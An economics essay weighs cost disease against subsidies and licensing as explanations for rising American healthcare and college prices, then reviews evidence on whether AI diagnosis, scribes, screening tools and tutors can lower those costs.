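The rival explanation is that subsidies raise demand while restrictions limit supply, which pushes prices up. Suppose the doctors in a town can see 1,000 patients a week, and licensing rules keep new doctors out. Patients are willing to pay $100 a visit. If the government then pays half of every bill, the price can rise to $200 because patients still pay only $100 themselves. The doctors see the same 1,000 patients and earn twice as much. If new doctors could move in freely, the subsidy would mostly lead to more visits instead of higher prices.

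Andreessen's forecast of a $100 television and a $1 million degree came with a chart of American consumer prices since 2000, which the economist Mark Perry had made popular. Prices for televisions, toys and software fall, while those for hospital services and college tuition roughly triple in dollar terms and consumer prices as a whole rise by about three-quarters. Andreessen coloured the falling lines blue and the rising ones red, and described them as two economies, with the regulated sectors in red.

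The chart cannot show which explanation is better, because most of the red lines are for things that are both labour-intensive and either heavily regulated or heavily subsidised. Both explanations predict that hospital care and college would be near the top. College textbooks are a better test because they are also among the red lines, even though they are manufactured goods and printing has not become harder. Professors choose textbooks but students pay for them, so publishers had little reason to compete on price. For textbooks, at least, that explains more of the price rise than cost disease does.

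The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Tabarrok's at George Mason University, made the fullest case that government policy raised prices. Writing for Econlib in June 2019, he accepted Helland and Tabarrok's facts but doubted that cost disease caused even half of the increase in healthcare and education prices. He argued that governments spend enormous sums on both, which raises demand for their workers and therefore their pay. If customers paid the full cost themselves, he argued, prices could easily fall by 50% or more.

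Caplan also argued that a fixed amount of regulation can explain a rising price. Suppose a city caps rents at $500 a month in 1960, when most flats cost far less. The cap has no effect at first, but as market rents rise past $500, it causes a housing shortage that gets steadily worse. Similarly, a fixed rule that only doctors may do certain work costs patients more each year as doctors' pay rises. Without the rule, he thinks, clinics would have moved much more of this work to nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training and are paid less than doctors.

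In his reply, Marginal Revolution's *SlateStarCodex and Caplan on ‘Why Are the Prices So Damn High?’* (2019), Tabarrok agreed that regulation raises prices and that admitting more foreign doctors would lower them. But he argued that regulation does not explain well why some prices rose while others fell, because nearly every industry is regulated. Regulators control the size and colour of a car's lights, its emissions, its fuel economy and, in many states, who may sell it, yet cars became cheaper. He also compared goods with the services that maintain them. New cars and clothes became cheaper, while car repair, tailoring and dry cleaning became dearer, even though hardly anyone subsidises tailors.

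Caplan answered that immigration law makes the supply of labour much more restricted than the supply of steel or parts, so it adds most to the price of whatever uses the most labour. He also pointed out that Helland and Tabarrok never tested government funding. He proposed that prices would rise most in industries where government pays the largest share, and expected healthcare and education to fit this pattern. They probably would, but both also employ many skilled workers whose jobs are hard to automate, so these two examples cannot separate the effect of the funding from the effect of the labour.

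Kling, in *The Tabarrok rejoinder*, offered another reason why the prices of cars and repairs diverged. The United States imported many more cars and shoes after 1950, but repairs can't be imported. Cheap foreign labour lowered the price of goods without making American workers more productive, which might also explain why many of them do not feel richer. The economist John Cochrane, who summed up the pattern as "objects got cheap, people got expensive", also credited globalisation, along with automation, but Cochrane (2019) suspected a lot of waste in hospitals and universities too.

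Tabarrok's comparison is still the best single argument that services become dearer without any subsidy, but the size of the increases also matters. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, the price of car repair rose by 75%, while the prices of healthcare and of legal and accounting services more than tripled. Legal and accounting services also depend on licensed graduates but get little public money, so skilled labour may be enough to explain most of the increase in the price of healthcare. Subsidies may have done more to increase the amount of care. The prices of schooling and college rose to more than five times their 1950 level, well beyond those of other skilled services, so the case for an additional cause is stronger for education.

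Helland and Tabarrok also argued that costs rose at similar rates in public schools, which face little competition, and in colleges, which compete for students. This suggests that neither monopoly nor competition is to blame. In a later Econlib post, Caplan explained why private providers might copy public ones. Private schools compete with free public schools, so they have to be clearly better to attract anyone. If the state adds sports and specialist teachers, private schools have to add them too, and cheap private schools disappear. This argument is convincing for schools but less so for higher education, because public colleges charge tuition and leave more room for cheaper competitors.

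### What subsidies do to prices and spending

The best studies of student aid find that colleges keep part of it, at least in some markets. In *Credit Supply and the Rise in College Tuition* (2019), David Lucca, Taylor Nadauld and Karen Shen studied the increases in federal student loan limits in the late 2000s. Colleges where more students had been borrowing the old maximum gained more from the change and raised tuition more. For each extra dollar of subsidised loans, tuition rose by about 60 cents. The effect was strongest at private colleges and in expensive or vocational programmes.

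Stephanie Cellini and Claudia Goldin, in *Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?* (2014), compared for-profit colleges whose students could get federal aid with similar ones whose students could not. The colleges with aid charged about 78% more, a difference about equal to the aid in dollars. The two groups may differ in ways the data do not capture, but the close match between the price difference and the aid suggests that the colleges took the aid into account when setting prices. Both results are hard to apply to public universities, which teach most American students and where state governments influence tuition.

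Experiments have tested how health insurance affects spending on care. Between 1974 and 1982 the RAND Corporation randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans. Total spending on care was about 30% lower for families who had to pay most of their costs, up to a yearly limit, than for those with free care, and the average person's health was no worse. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that coverage raised total spending on a person's care by about 25% in the first year.

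Those experiments measured how much care people use. They could not measure how insurance affects prices, because a few thousand families are too few to change what a hospital charges or whether it builds a new wing. Finkelstein's earlier study, *The Aggregate Effects of Health Insurance* (2007), compared whole regions when Medicare began in the mid-1960s, since Medicare changed more in regions where far fewer older people had been insured. Medicare's effect on hospital spending was more than six times what the evidence on individuals would have predicted, partly because hospitals expanded and adopted new treatments. Finkelstein suggested that the spread of insurance might explain about half of the growth in real health spending per person between 1950 and 1990.

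Tabarrok objected that health prices did not start rising much faster after Medicare arrived. Caplan replied that their growth would have slowed without Medicare. The national trend cannot show who is right. Comparing regions gives much better evidence, and it supports Caplan on spending, but it does not show how much of the extra spending went on higher prices and how much on additional care.

Scott Sumner, another economist who writes for Econlib, looked at the price of plastic surgery, which insurance rarely covers. It had risen by 32% since the late 1990s, while consumer prices had risen by 47% and other medical prices had risen much faster than either. This surprised him because plastic surgeons need the same long training and licences as other surgeons, so he had expected subsidies to affect mainly the number of operations. He concluded that subsidies probably raise prices too.

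Veterinary care seems to count against the subsidy explanation. Kling, who favours that explanation, admitted that veterinary prices had risen even faster than those of human healthcare, although the government does not pay for pets' treatment. He also noted that health spending had grown at similar rates in most developed countries despite their quite different health systems, though patients in nearly all of them pay only a small part of the bill. Sumner argued that licensing holds the number of vets far below demand. But the supply of plastic surgeons is restricted too, so licensing alone cannot explain why the price of veterinary care rose so much and that of plastic surgery so little. Vets can now offer scans and cancer treatment that hardly existed for animals a generation ago, so some of the apparent price rise is probably the cost of more treatment.

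### What a count of regulations measures

Helland and Tabarrok's finding that regulation did not predict prices relies on RegData, a project that uses software to count restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", in the Code of Federal Regulations. The software also estimates which industries each passage applies to. This method measures the volume of federal rules across many industries reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of the rules that Caplan and Andreessen complain about.

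It covers only federal rules, but states decide who may practise medicine, what nurses may do without a doctor, who may teach in a public school and, in many places, whether anyone may open a new hospital. It also gives a trivial rule the same weight as an important one. In 1997, for example, Congress capped the number of training posts that Medicare would pay for in most hospitals. New doctors need such a post before they can practise, so that short provision may have affected the supply of doctors more than thousands of words of rules about paperwork. As Caplan objected, comparing growth in rules with growth in prices also misses any rule that does more harm each year without changing.

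So the test is good evidence against the claim that a growing volume of federal rules drove prices up, but it is weak evidence about licensing or limits on the number of doctors. Caplan's argument also has a gap, because a fixed rule can only do increasing damage if something else is changing, as market rents were in his example. In healthcare, one of the changes was the rising pay of skilled workers, which is cost disease. Letting nurse practitioners treat more patients would lower the cost of a visit, perhaps by a lot. But their pay would keep rising with everyone else's, so the cost of a visit would start to climb again from that lower level.

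Cost disease therefore best explains why services in general have become more expensive relative to goods, year after year, under very different policies. Restrictions and subsidies better explain why American healthcare is so expensive at any given time, why Americans use so much of it, and why college prices pulled so far ahead of wages. Caplan's claim that cost disease accounts for less than half of the increase may be right for college, but neither he nor Tabarrok has evidence that could settle it for healthcare.

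The two men also disagreed about AI. Tabarrok wrote in 2019 that the trend would reverse only when robots and AI improved productivity faster in services than in manufacturing. Caplan predicted that the technology would barely change education and would change healthcare only modestly. He argued that organisations that depend on government money have little reason to cut costs, and that old rules would stop those that tried.

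### Prices since 2016

Helland and Tabarrok's price data end in 2016, and the trend has weakened since, most clearly for college. According to the College Board's *Trends in College Pricing* for 2025, new full-time in-state students at public four-year colleges paid an average of about $4,450 in tuition and fees after grants in 2012–13 and about $2,300 in 2025–26, both in 2025 dollars. At private non-profit colleges, the average fell from about $19,800 in 2006–07 to about $16,900 in 2025–26. Even the published price at public colleges has risen more slowly than inflation over the past decade. Housing and food, which now cost many students more than tuition does, have not become cheaper in the same way.

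Factors other than cheaper teaching could explain this fall. States restored much of the funding they had cut after the 2008 financial crisis, so taxpayers again pay more of the cost. Enrolment has dropped since about 2010, and colleges compete for students with larger discounts. Federal loan limits for undergraduates have not changed since 2008, so inflation has steadily reduced their real value. The fall is therefore consistent with the finding that larger loans raised tuition, but too much else changed at the same time to attribute it to the limits. New caps on federal loans to graduate students, which took effect in July 2026, should provide a better test once there are a few years of tuition data.

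Healthcare prices and spending have diverged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of medical care prices rose by about 17% between 2019 and 2025, while consumer prices overall rose by about 26%, so medical care became slightly cheaper relative to other things. This was partly because insurers and government programmes set many medical prices in advance, so inflation reaches them late. By 2025 hospital prices were again rising about twice as fast as prices in general. Premiums for employer-provided family coverage rose by about 26% between 2020 and 2025, roughly in line with wages, according to an annual survey by KFF, a health research organisation.

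Total health spending kept growing, by more than 7% in both 2023 and 2024. Government statisticians attribute most of that growth to people using more care and more intensive treatment, and less of it to higher prices.

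## Can AI make healthcare cheaper?

Healthcare accounts for most of what the United States spends on healthcare, education and energy, so the argument for sharing AI's gains through lower prices depends heavily on it. Healthcare spending reached $15,474 per person in 2024, according to the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2026). The table shows where most of the money went, using figures from the American Medical Association's *More utilization drives U.S. health spending*. The insurance row is a rougher estimate.

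| | Spending, 2024 | Share of total | Tasks AI can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | $1.63 trillion | 31% | Read scans, write notes, plan staffing |
| Physicians' services | $829 billion | 16% | Take histories, suggest diagnoses and treatments |
| Prescription drugs from pharmacies | $467 billion | 9% | Propose new molecules, find patients for trials |
| Clinical services outside hospitals | $281 billion | 5% | Read test results, write notes |
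| Running public and private insurance | about $350 billion | 7% | Check claims, answer calls, draft decisions |

Clinical labour has no row of its own because most of these rows include it. Khosla's figure of $350 billion for doctors' pay is about 7% of all health spending, so if AI did all of doctors' work for free, the direct saving would be less than a tenth of the total. Alexander's figure of a fifth is closer to the whole income of doctors' practices and clinics, which also covers nurses, receptionists and rent. Hospitals spend more than half of their budgets on staff, but much of that pays for physical work, such as operating, inserting drips and turning patients in bed, and software does little of this. Hospitals accounted for 40% of the growth in health spending between 2022 and 2024, according to KFF's *Hospital Spending Accounted for 40% of the Growth in National Health Spending*.

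AI helps drug development most at the discovery stage, but clinical trials take more of the time and money, and patents let makers charge far more than a drug costs to produce. Administration looks more promising because it is mostly reading and writing. Hospitals and clinics also employ many people to send bills and argue with insurers, and estimates of total administrative costs range from about 15% to 30% of health spending. One developer told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) that its medical coding software had saved a five-hospital system more than $1 million a year in its emergency departments.

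### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft announced some of the strongest results on diagnosis in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who discuss what to ask and which tests to order. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes how the system is evaluated. It starts with a few lines about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second AI model answers from the full case record, and makes up a realistic result if the record has none. When the system settles on a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the true one.

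Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, got 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and the internet and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the tests. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Nancy Lapid, Reuters, 2026) reported that investigations cost less when the AI planned them. A version designed to save money still got 81% of the hard cases right, at less than half the cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. But greater accuracy does not guarantee lower costs. In an earlier round of the test, physicians' investigations cost an average of $2,963 per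 case. OpenAI's o3 model, working without Microsoft's panel, was far more accurate, but its investigations cost $7,850.

These estimates are for simulated patients, so no one's bill fell. The patients were also ill enough to be written up in a medical journal or seen in an emergency department, so the results are a poor guide to what AI would do with people who need no tests.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) found the opposite result on cost in more ordinary care. Researchers gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and priced each system's plan at Medicare rates. The AI plans cost $314 on average, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans. For the two-thirds of visits in which the physician ordered no tests, every AI system recommended some. Systems built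 for medicine recommended no less care than general chatbots. Telling the AI systems to consider cost narrowed the gap with physicians but did not close it.

The comparison covered costs but not patients' health, so some of the extra tests might have found something. Still, the two results are consistent. Doctors order many tests for a baffling illness, so a better diagnostician can save money by choosing them well. For a sore throat they may order none, which leaves no testing costs to cut. Ordinary visits are far more common, so an AI that orders tests by default could easily cost more than it saves.

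### Mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening offers much better evidence on labour, because researchers tested AI on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European programmes. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

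Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could easily be due to chance. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) describes interim results in which radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do.

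This saves skilled labour with no loss of quality. But the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness, as an expert noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. It also could not have lowered the price women pay, because screening in Sweden is free. Total spending could rise or fall. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, so more women started treatment. Early treatment may avoid more expensive treatment later, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

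The labour saving would be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. Medicare pays roughly $130 for a screening mammogram, and only about a quarter of that is for the reading. The rest covers the machine, the technician and the premises. RadNet, a large American chain of imaging centres, has offered women an AI reading for about $40 extra, which makes the visit more thorough but raises its price.

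### Clinics in Kenya

AI might matter more in poorer countries because doctors are scarce there. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with three-year diplomas provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of them a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes.

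*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI tool that supports clinicians' decisions. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

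A later randomised trial, led mostly by independent researchers, measured patients' health directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics made the estimate favour the tool, but the result could still have been due to chance. Notes and treatment plans were better with AI, so the tool probably improved decisions that rarely change how a patient feels two weeks later. The tool also used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than today's best models.

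In this trial, which is unusual in measuring costs, the AI tool improved care for nearly the same money. Running it cost four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, a saving of 11 cents before the cost of building, installing and maintaining the tool. The researchers compared drug costs only after seeing the main results, so the saving needs confirming. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool saved no labour, and the researchers did not report any change in what clinics charged.

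### How AI notes raise the bill

AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the doctor's notes, have spread faster in American clinics than any other medical AI. In one study they saved clinicians two minutes per appointment, or 20% of the time spent on notes, according to GAO. The share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21% to 28% between 2024 and 2026.

Better notes can also make the same visit more expensive. American doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels of complexity, and the notes have to justify the level. Medicare pays roughly $90 for a common middle level and $130 for the next one up. Suppose a doctor's time costs a clinic $180 an hour, so saving two minutes per visit is worth $6. If fuller notes move one visit in five up a level, insurers pay an extra $8 per visit on average. The clinic gains $14 per visit, and everyone else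 pays more for care.

Trilliant Health, a data company, studied billing at six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. Visits shifted towards more expensive codes at all six (HLTH, 2026). HLTH also found one seller of the software advertising about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician. Riverside Health, which has given a scribe to about 450 clinicians, told Healthcare Brew that its codes had risen because its notes were more complete. In a University of California, San Francisco study described by Advisory Board (2026), physicians with a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year, perhaps partly because they had time to see more patients.

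Insurers have reported a larger effect in hospitals. Blue Health Intelligence, the data arm of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, analysed claims for about 62 million people and attributed roughly a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to more intensive coding, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. At the hospitals where recorded complexity grew most, the share of maternity patients coded with anaemia from blood loss rose from 4% to more than 12% in under three years, without a matching rise in treatment.

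In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population and the legal duty to code correctly. Hospitals and insurers both have money at stake. The insurers' estimate covers all intensive coding, whether or not AI caused it. Trilliant's data run from 2018 to 2024, and new rules in 2021 had already made higher billing levels easier to justify. There is fairly good evidence that scribes raise billing codes, but the added national spending could still be small. If a million doctors each billed $3,000 more, the total would be $3 billion, or less than 0.1% of health spending.

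Some of the higher billing codes are probably correct. Trilliant's Allison Oakes said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors had probably been billing for less work than they did. That answers an accusation of fraud, but the payer still pays more for the same visit. In an article summarised by Awesome Capital (2026), University of Minnesota researchers argue that organisations using AI scribes could keep most or all of the extra money payers spend.

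### Insurers and hospitals against each other

Insurers have started paying some claims at a lower level than the doctor billed. They also use software to decide which claims to question. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Hospitals use AI to write appeals against rejected claims. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to review requests for certain procedures and earn a share of the money they save by preventing unnecessary care.

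Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on software that wins it an extra $3 million from an insurer, and the insurer then spends $1 million on software that gets the $3 million back. Each purchase made sense, because either side would have lost money without it. But together they are $2 million worse off, and no patient has received better care. AI can also make it worthwhile to dispute claims too small to justify paying a clerk.

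Administration would become cheaper if healthcare providers and insurers used AI to settle claims under clear, shared rules and needed fewer people to do it. Some AI reviews may also prevent treatment that wouldn't help patients. Whether these gains outweigh the cost of both sides using AI to dispute claims depends more on billing rules than on how well the software reads medical records.

### Why new medical technology usually raised spending

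AI could make some treatments cheaper while total spending on healthcare rises, as has happened with earlier technology. Around 1990, surgeons began removing gallbladders through small cuts, using a camera, and patients recovered much faster. Antonio Legorreta and colleagues studied a large American health plan and found that the cost of each operation fell by about 25%. But the plan's total spending on gallbladder disease rose by about 11%, because patients who would once have put up with their gallstones now chose surgery.

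In 2001, the economists David Cutler and Mark McClellan described how a new treatment may save money by replacing an older one, but raises spending when it reaches people who previously went untreated. They found that the cost of treating a heart attack rose by about $10,000 between 1984 and 1998, as more patients received surgery and other intensive treatment. Life expectancy after a heart attack rose by about a year, which they valued at far more than $10,000.

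Sheila Smith, Joseph Newhouse and Mark Freeland estimated in 2009 that new technology accounted for between 27% and 48% of the growth in American health spending since 1960. These estimates are uncertain because economists cannot measure medical technology directly. Instead, they attribute to technology whatever growth income, insurance, ageing and prices don't explain.

In 1991, Burton Weisbrod argued that medical inventions often add to costs because insurers pay for whatever works. A company then earns more from a slightly better treatment at twice the price than from an equally good one at half the price. In most other industries, cheaper versions find buyers. On this view, the pattern could change, and AI developers would build more money-saving tools if payers rewarded them. AI scribes fit his account well, since they sell partly because of the revenue they bring in.

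### How much should a rich country spend on health?

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones gave a simple mathematical form to their argument that people sensibly spend a larger share on health as they get richer. A person's wellbeing over a lifetime is the number of years they live multiplied by how much they enjoy each year. Spending on health adds years, and other spending makes each year better. If *h* is spending on health and *c* is spending on everything else, the best split is:

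*h/c = a/b*

Here *a* is the percentage by which life gets longer when health spending rises by 1%, and *b* is the percentage by which a year gets better when other spending rises by 1%. An extra dollar spent on health raises lifetime wellbeing in proportion to *a/h*, and an extra dollar spent on other things raises it in proportion to *b/c*. The formula follows because these two gains are equal at the best split. If they weren't, the person could gain by moving money to the kind of spending with the larger gain.

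Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5. The person should then spend $1 on health for every $5 on other things, which makes health 17% of total spending, close to its share of the American economy today. As people get richer, *b* falls, because each further purchase adds less enjoyment. If *b* falls to 0.25 and *a* does not change, the best share for health rises to 29%. Hall and Jones projected that the best share would probably exceed 30% by the middle of the century.

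The formula helps clarify the disagreement between Cowen and Altman about future health spending. Suppose AI halves the price of all care, but a given percentage increase in care still adds as much to life as before. Then *a* and *b* don't change, so people spend the same share of their income on health and get twice as much care. Total spending falls only if *a* falls, for example because a few cheap cures leave little else worth buying. Altman expects roughly this, while Cowen expects new treatments to keep extra spending worthwhile.

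Hall and Jones show that spending a rising share of income on health can be sensible, but they do not show that Americans spend the right amount now. In the RAND experiment, families given free care used more of it but were no healthier on average. Many other rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on health than the United States, and their people live longer, though diet, violence and accidents explain part of the difference in lifespan. Some American spending could therefore probably be cut without shortening anyone's life, and AI would save money if it helped doctors identify that spending.

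### Can AI treat patients without a doctor?

A tool that advises a doctor adds to the cost of the doctor's pay, so larger savings may require AI to work alone. American law mostly prevents this. States allow only licensed people to diagnose and prescribe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, though a 2016 law exempts some programs that advise clinicians if they can check the reasons for the advice. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but nearly all of them leave the decision to a person.

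An early exception was IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor reading them. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh, where patients with no disease could leave without seeing a specialist. Specialists completed care for 1.59 patients an hour with the AI, about 40% more than the 1.14 without it. The trial measured productivity, not fees, but it shows why it matters whether AI can work without a clinician. In Kenya, where a clinician still saw every patient, the median visit was no shorter with AI.

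In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot is part of a state programme that relaxes certain rules for companies testing AI. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but not controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could work alone. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance for the AI, because it was unclear who would be liable for a mistake.

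Patients paid $4 per renewal at the launch, far less than an office visit costs, so here AI led directly to a low price. The company had told regulators that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but it does not show that patients do as well as they would with a doctor, and urgent care is different work from renewing prescriptions. A renewal is also one of the easier decisions in medicine, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug.

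Other states have restricted AI instead. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy on its own. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs where a state permits it and the FDA has authorised the system. Wider permission would let AI compete with doctors instead of only assisting them, much as looser licensing rules would let nurse practitioners do.

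### When a cheaper task makes a cheaper episode of care

An episode of care is everything a patient receives for one problem. Its cost is the total of each item's price multiplied by the quantity used. Suppose treating back pain takes one $130 visit and six $100 sessions of physiotherapy, and one patient in ten also gets a $500 scan. The average episode costs $780. If AI halves the cost of the visit, it saves $65. But if it also raises the share of patients scanned to one in four, that adds an average of $75, and the episode becomes $10 more expensive. If it instead identifies patients who would recover just as well with three sessions, it saves $300 on each of them, compared with $130 from making the visit free.

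To lower costs much, a cheaper task has to be a large part of an episode of care or reduce the need for other parts. The time it frees also has to replace time that someone pays for. A doctor who saves two minutes on each of 20 patients gains 40 minutes a day. The clinic's cost per patient falls if the doctor uses that time to see more patients. If the doctor goes home on time instead, the cost stays the same, though this may still be a good use of the technology, since many doctors write notes late into the evening.

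Whether AI lowers spending also depends on how insurers pay hospitals. A hospital that charges for each scan loses revenue when AI makes a scan unnecessary, while one that receives a fixed sum for the whole episode of care keeps the saving. From 2016, Medicare tried fixed spending targets for hip and knee replacements, letting hospitals share in savings and making them repay some of any excess. Michael Barnett and colleagues found that spending per episode fell by about 3% compared with other areas, mainly because fewer patients went on to nursing homes and rehabilitation centres, and that complications did not rise. AI could enlarge this modest effect by giving hospitals more ways to avoid unnecessary care.

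Fixed payments can also reward insurers for recording more diagnoses. Medicare pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member, which is higher for members with more recorded illnesses. An insurer can raise its income by using AI to search medical records for extra diagnoses, even if nobody receives more treatment.

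## Can AI make education cheaper?

Schools and universities provide several services for one price. Besides teaching, schools look after children while their parents work, and universities award credentials that employers recognise. Some students also meet friends, spouses or business partners there. An AI tutor can replace some of the teaching, but it cannot supervise a room of seven-year-olds or introduce them to each other. Few employers would accept a record of chats as proof that someone knows statistics. When American schools closed in 2020, many lessons continued online, but parents of young children still had to stay at home with them or pay for childcare.

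A rough calculation shows how much this limits the savings in schools. American public schools spend about $17,000 per pupil a year and have about 15 pupils per teacher, so they spend around $255,000 per teacher. Roughly $100,000 of that goes to the teacher's pay and benefits, and the rest pays for buildings, buses, meals, administration, and staff who help children with disabilities. If AI took over all the teaching and schools replaced each teacher with a supervisor who costs $50,000, they would save $50,000 out of $255,000, or about a fifth. American public universities have less to save from cheaper teaching, because instruction is only about 30% of their spending.

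Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, has tried something similar. Its pupils learn academic subjects from software for about two hours a day, while adults called "guides" motivate them and run workshops in the afternoon. In 2025 most of its campuses charged $40,000 a year or more, a fee that clearly covers more than the software.

### Trials of AI tutors

AI could save the most money on teaching by providing tutoring, because a human tutor helps only one or a few pupils at a time. Intensive tutoring in the United States often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). On average, tutoring raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

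The World Bank tested a much cheaper programme in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). It used a lottery to choose among pupil volunteers, typically aged 15. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school over six weeks. They worked in pairs at a computer, practising English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, while a teacher gave them prompts and kept them on task. Pupils offered a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost the lottery. The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and each additional pupil would have cost about $9. Running it for a full school year would cost an estimated $124 per pupil.

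De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with a year and a half of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because Nigerian pupils normally learn so little in a year. Pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the effect includes up to 18 hours of additional supervised English. The researchers doubt that the extra time explains much of the gain, since tutoring in large groups usually has little effect, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the time from that of the AI. One school had a third of the pupils, and excluding it reduces the gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and AI, from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16.

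A trial in Sierra Leone avoided the problem of extra time because pupils used the AI during normal lessons. For eight weeks, teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their maths lessons, while other classes had standard teaching. Among the 1,423 pupils in the trial, those with AI scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, according to a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. Google helped run the trial and has a commercial interest in the result. Still, together with the Nigerian trial, it is good evidence that AI can improve teaching cheaply where schools are weak. Neither programme reduced school spending, because a teacher was in the room throughout.

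### Access without use

The American evidence is less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two years. In each school they randomly chose one or two grades to hold daily sessions for pupils who were behind, using the maths practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching and other software. Pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and 0.08 in the second year.

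Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per pupil per year, or about $2 for each hundredth of a standard deviation that it raised scores. If human tutoring costs $3,000 per pupil and raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the same gain costs $100. But the $15 leaves out the staff who ran the sessions. A teacher who costs $60 an hour and takes six pupils for half an hour a day costs about $900 per pupil over a 180-day school year. The district was already paying for these sessions and continued to do so.

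The AI may not have caused the improvement either, since Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. When pupils made mistakes in an exercise session, they usually didn't ask it for help. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most pupils, and the organisation has since redesigned the site so that Khanmigo starts automatically.

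Low use has been a problem in other programmes too. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of an AI tutor that students were supposed to use for an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. In a study described by Education Week (2026), between 40% and 47% of students left to work independently never opened the AI platform.

Having an AI tutor appear unprompted helps only a little. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos and colleagues studied more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district and gave some of them, chosen at random, a tutor that popped up during practice. These pupils worked more slowly but answered more accurately. A week later, they did no better overall on a test without AI, according to Walker and colleagues. Human tutors also make it harder for pupils to give up, because an adult is sitting with them. Schools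 still pay people to keep children working, even though software has made explanations nearly free.

### Helping tutors and teachers

AI could also reduce costs by making human tutors more productive. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that suggests replies to tutors who teach maths by text chat. They randomly gave it to about half of 783 tutors, who worked with 1,013 American pupils. Pupils passed a short test at the end of 66% of sessions with tutors who were given the tool, compared with 62% of sessions with the other tutors. For the lowest-rated tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56% to 65%, roughly the level of the better tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

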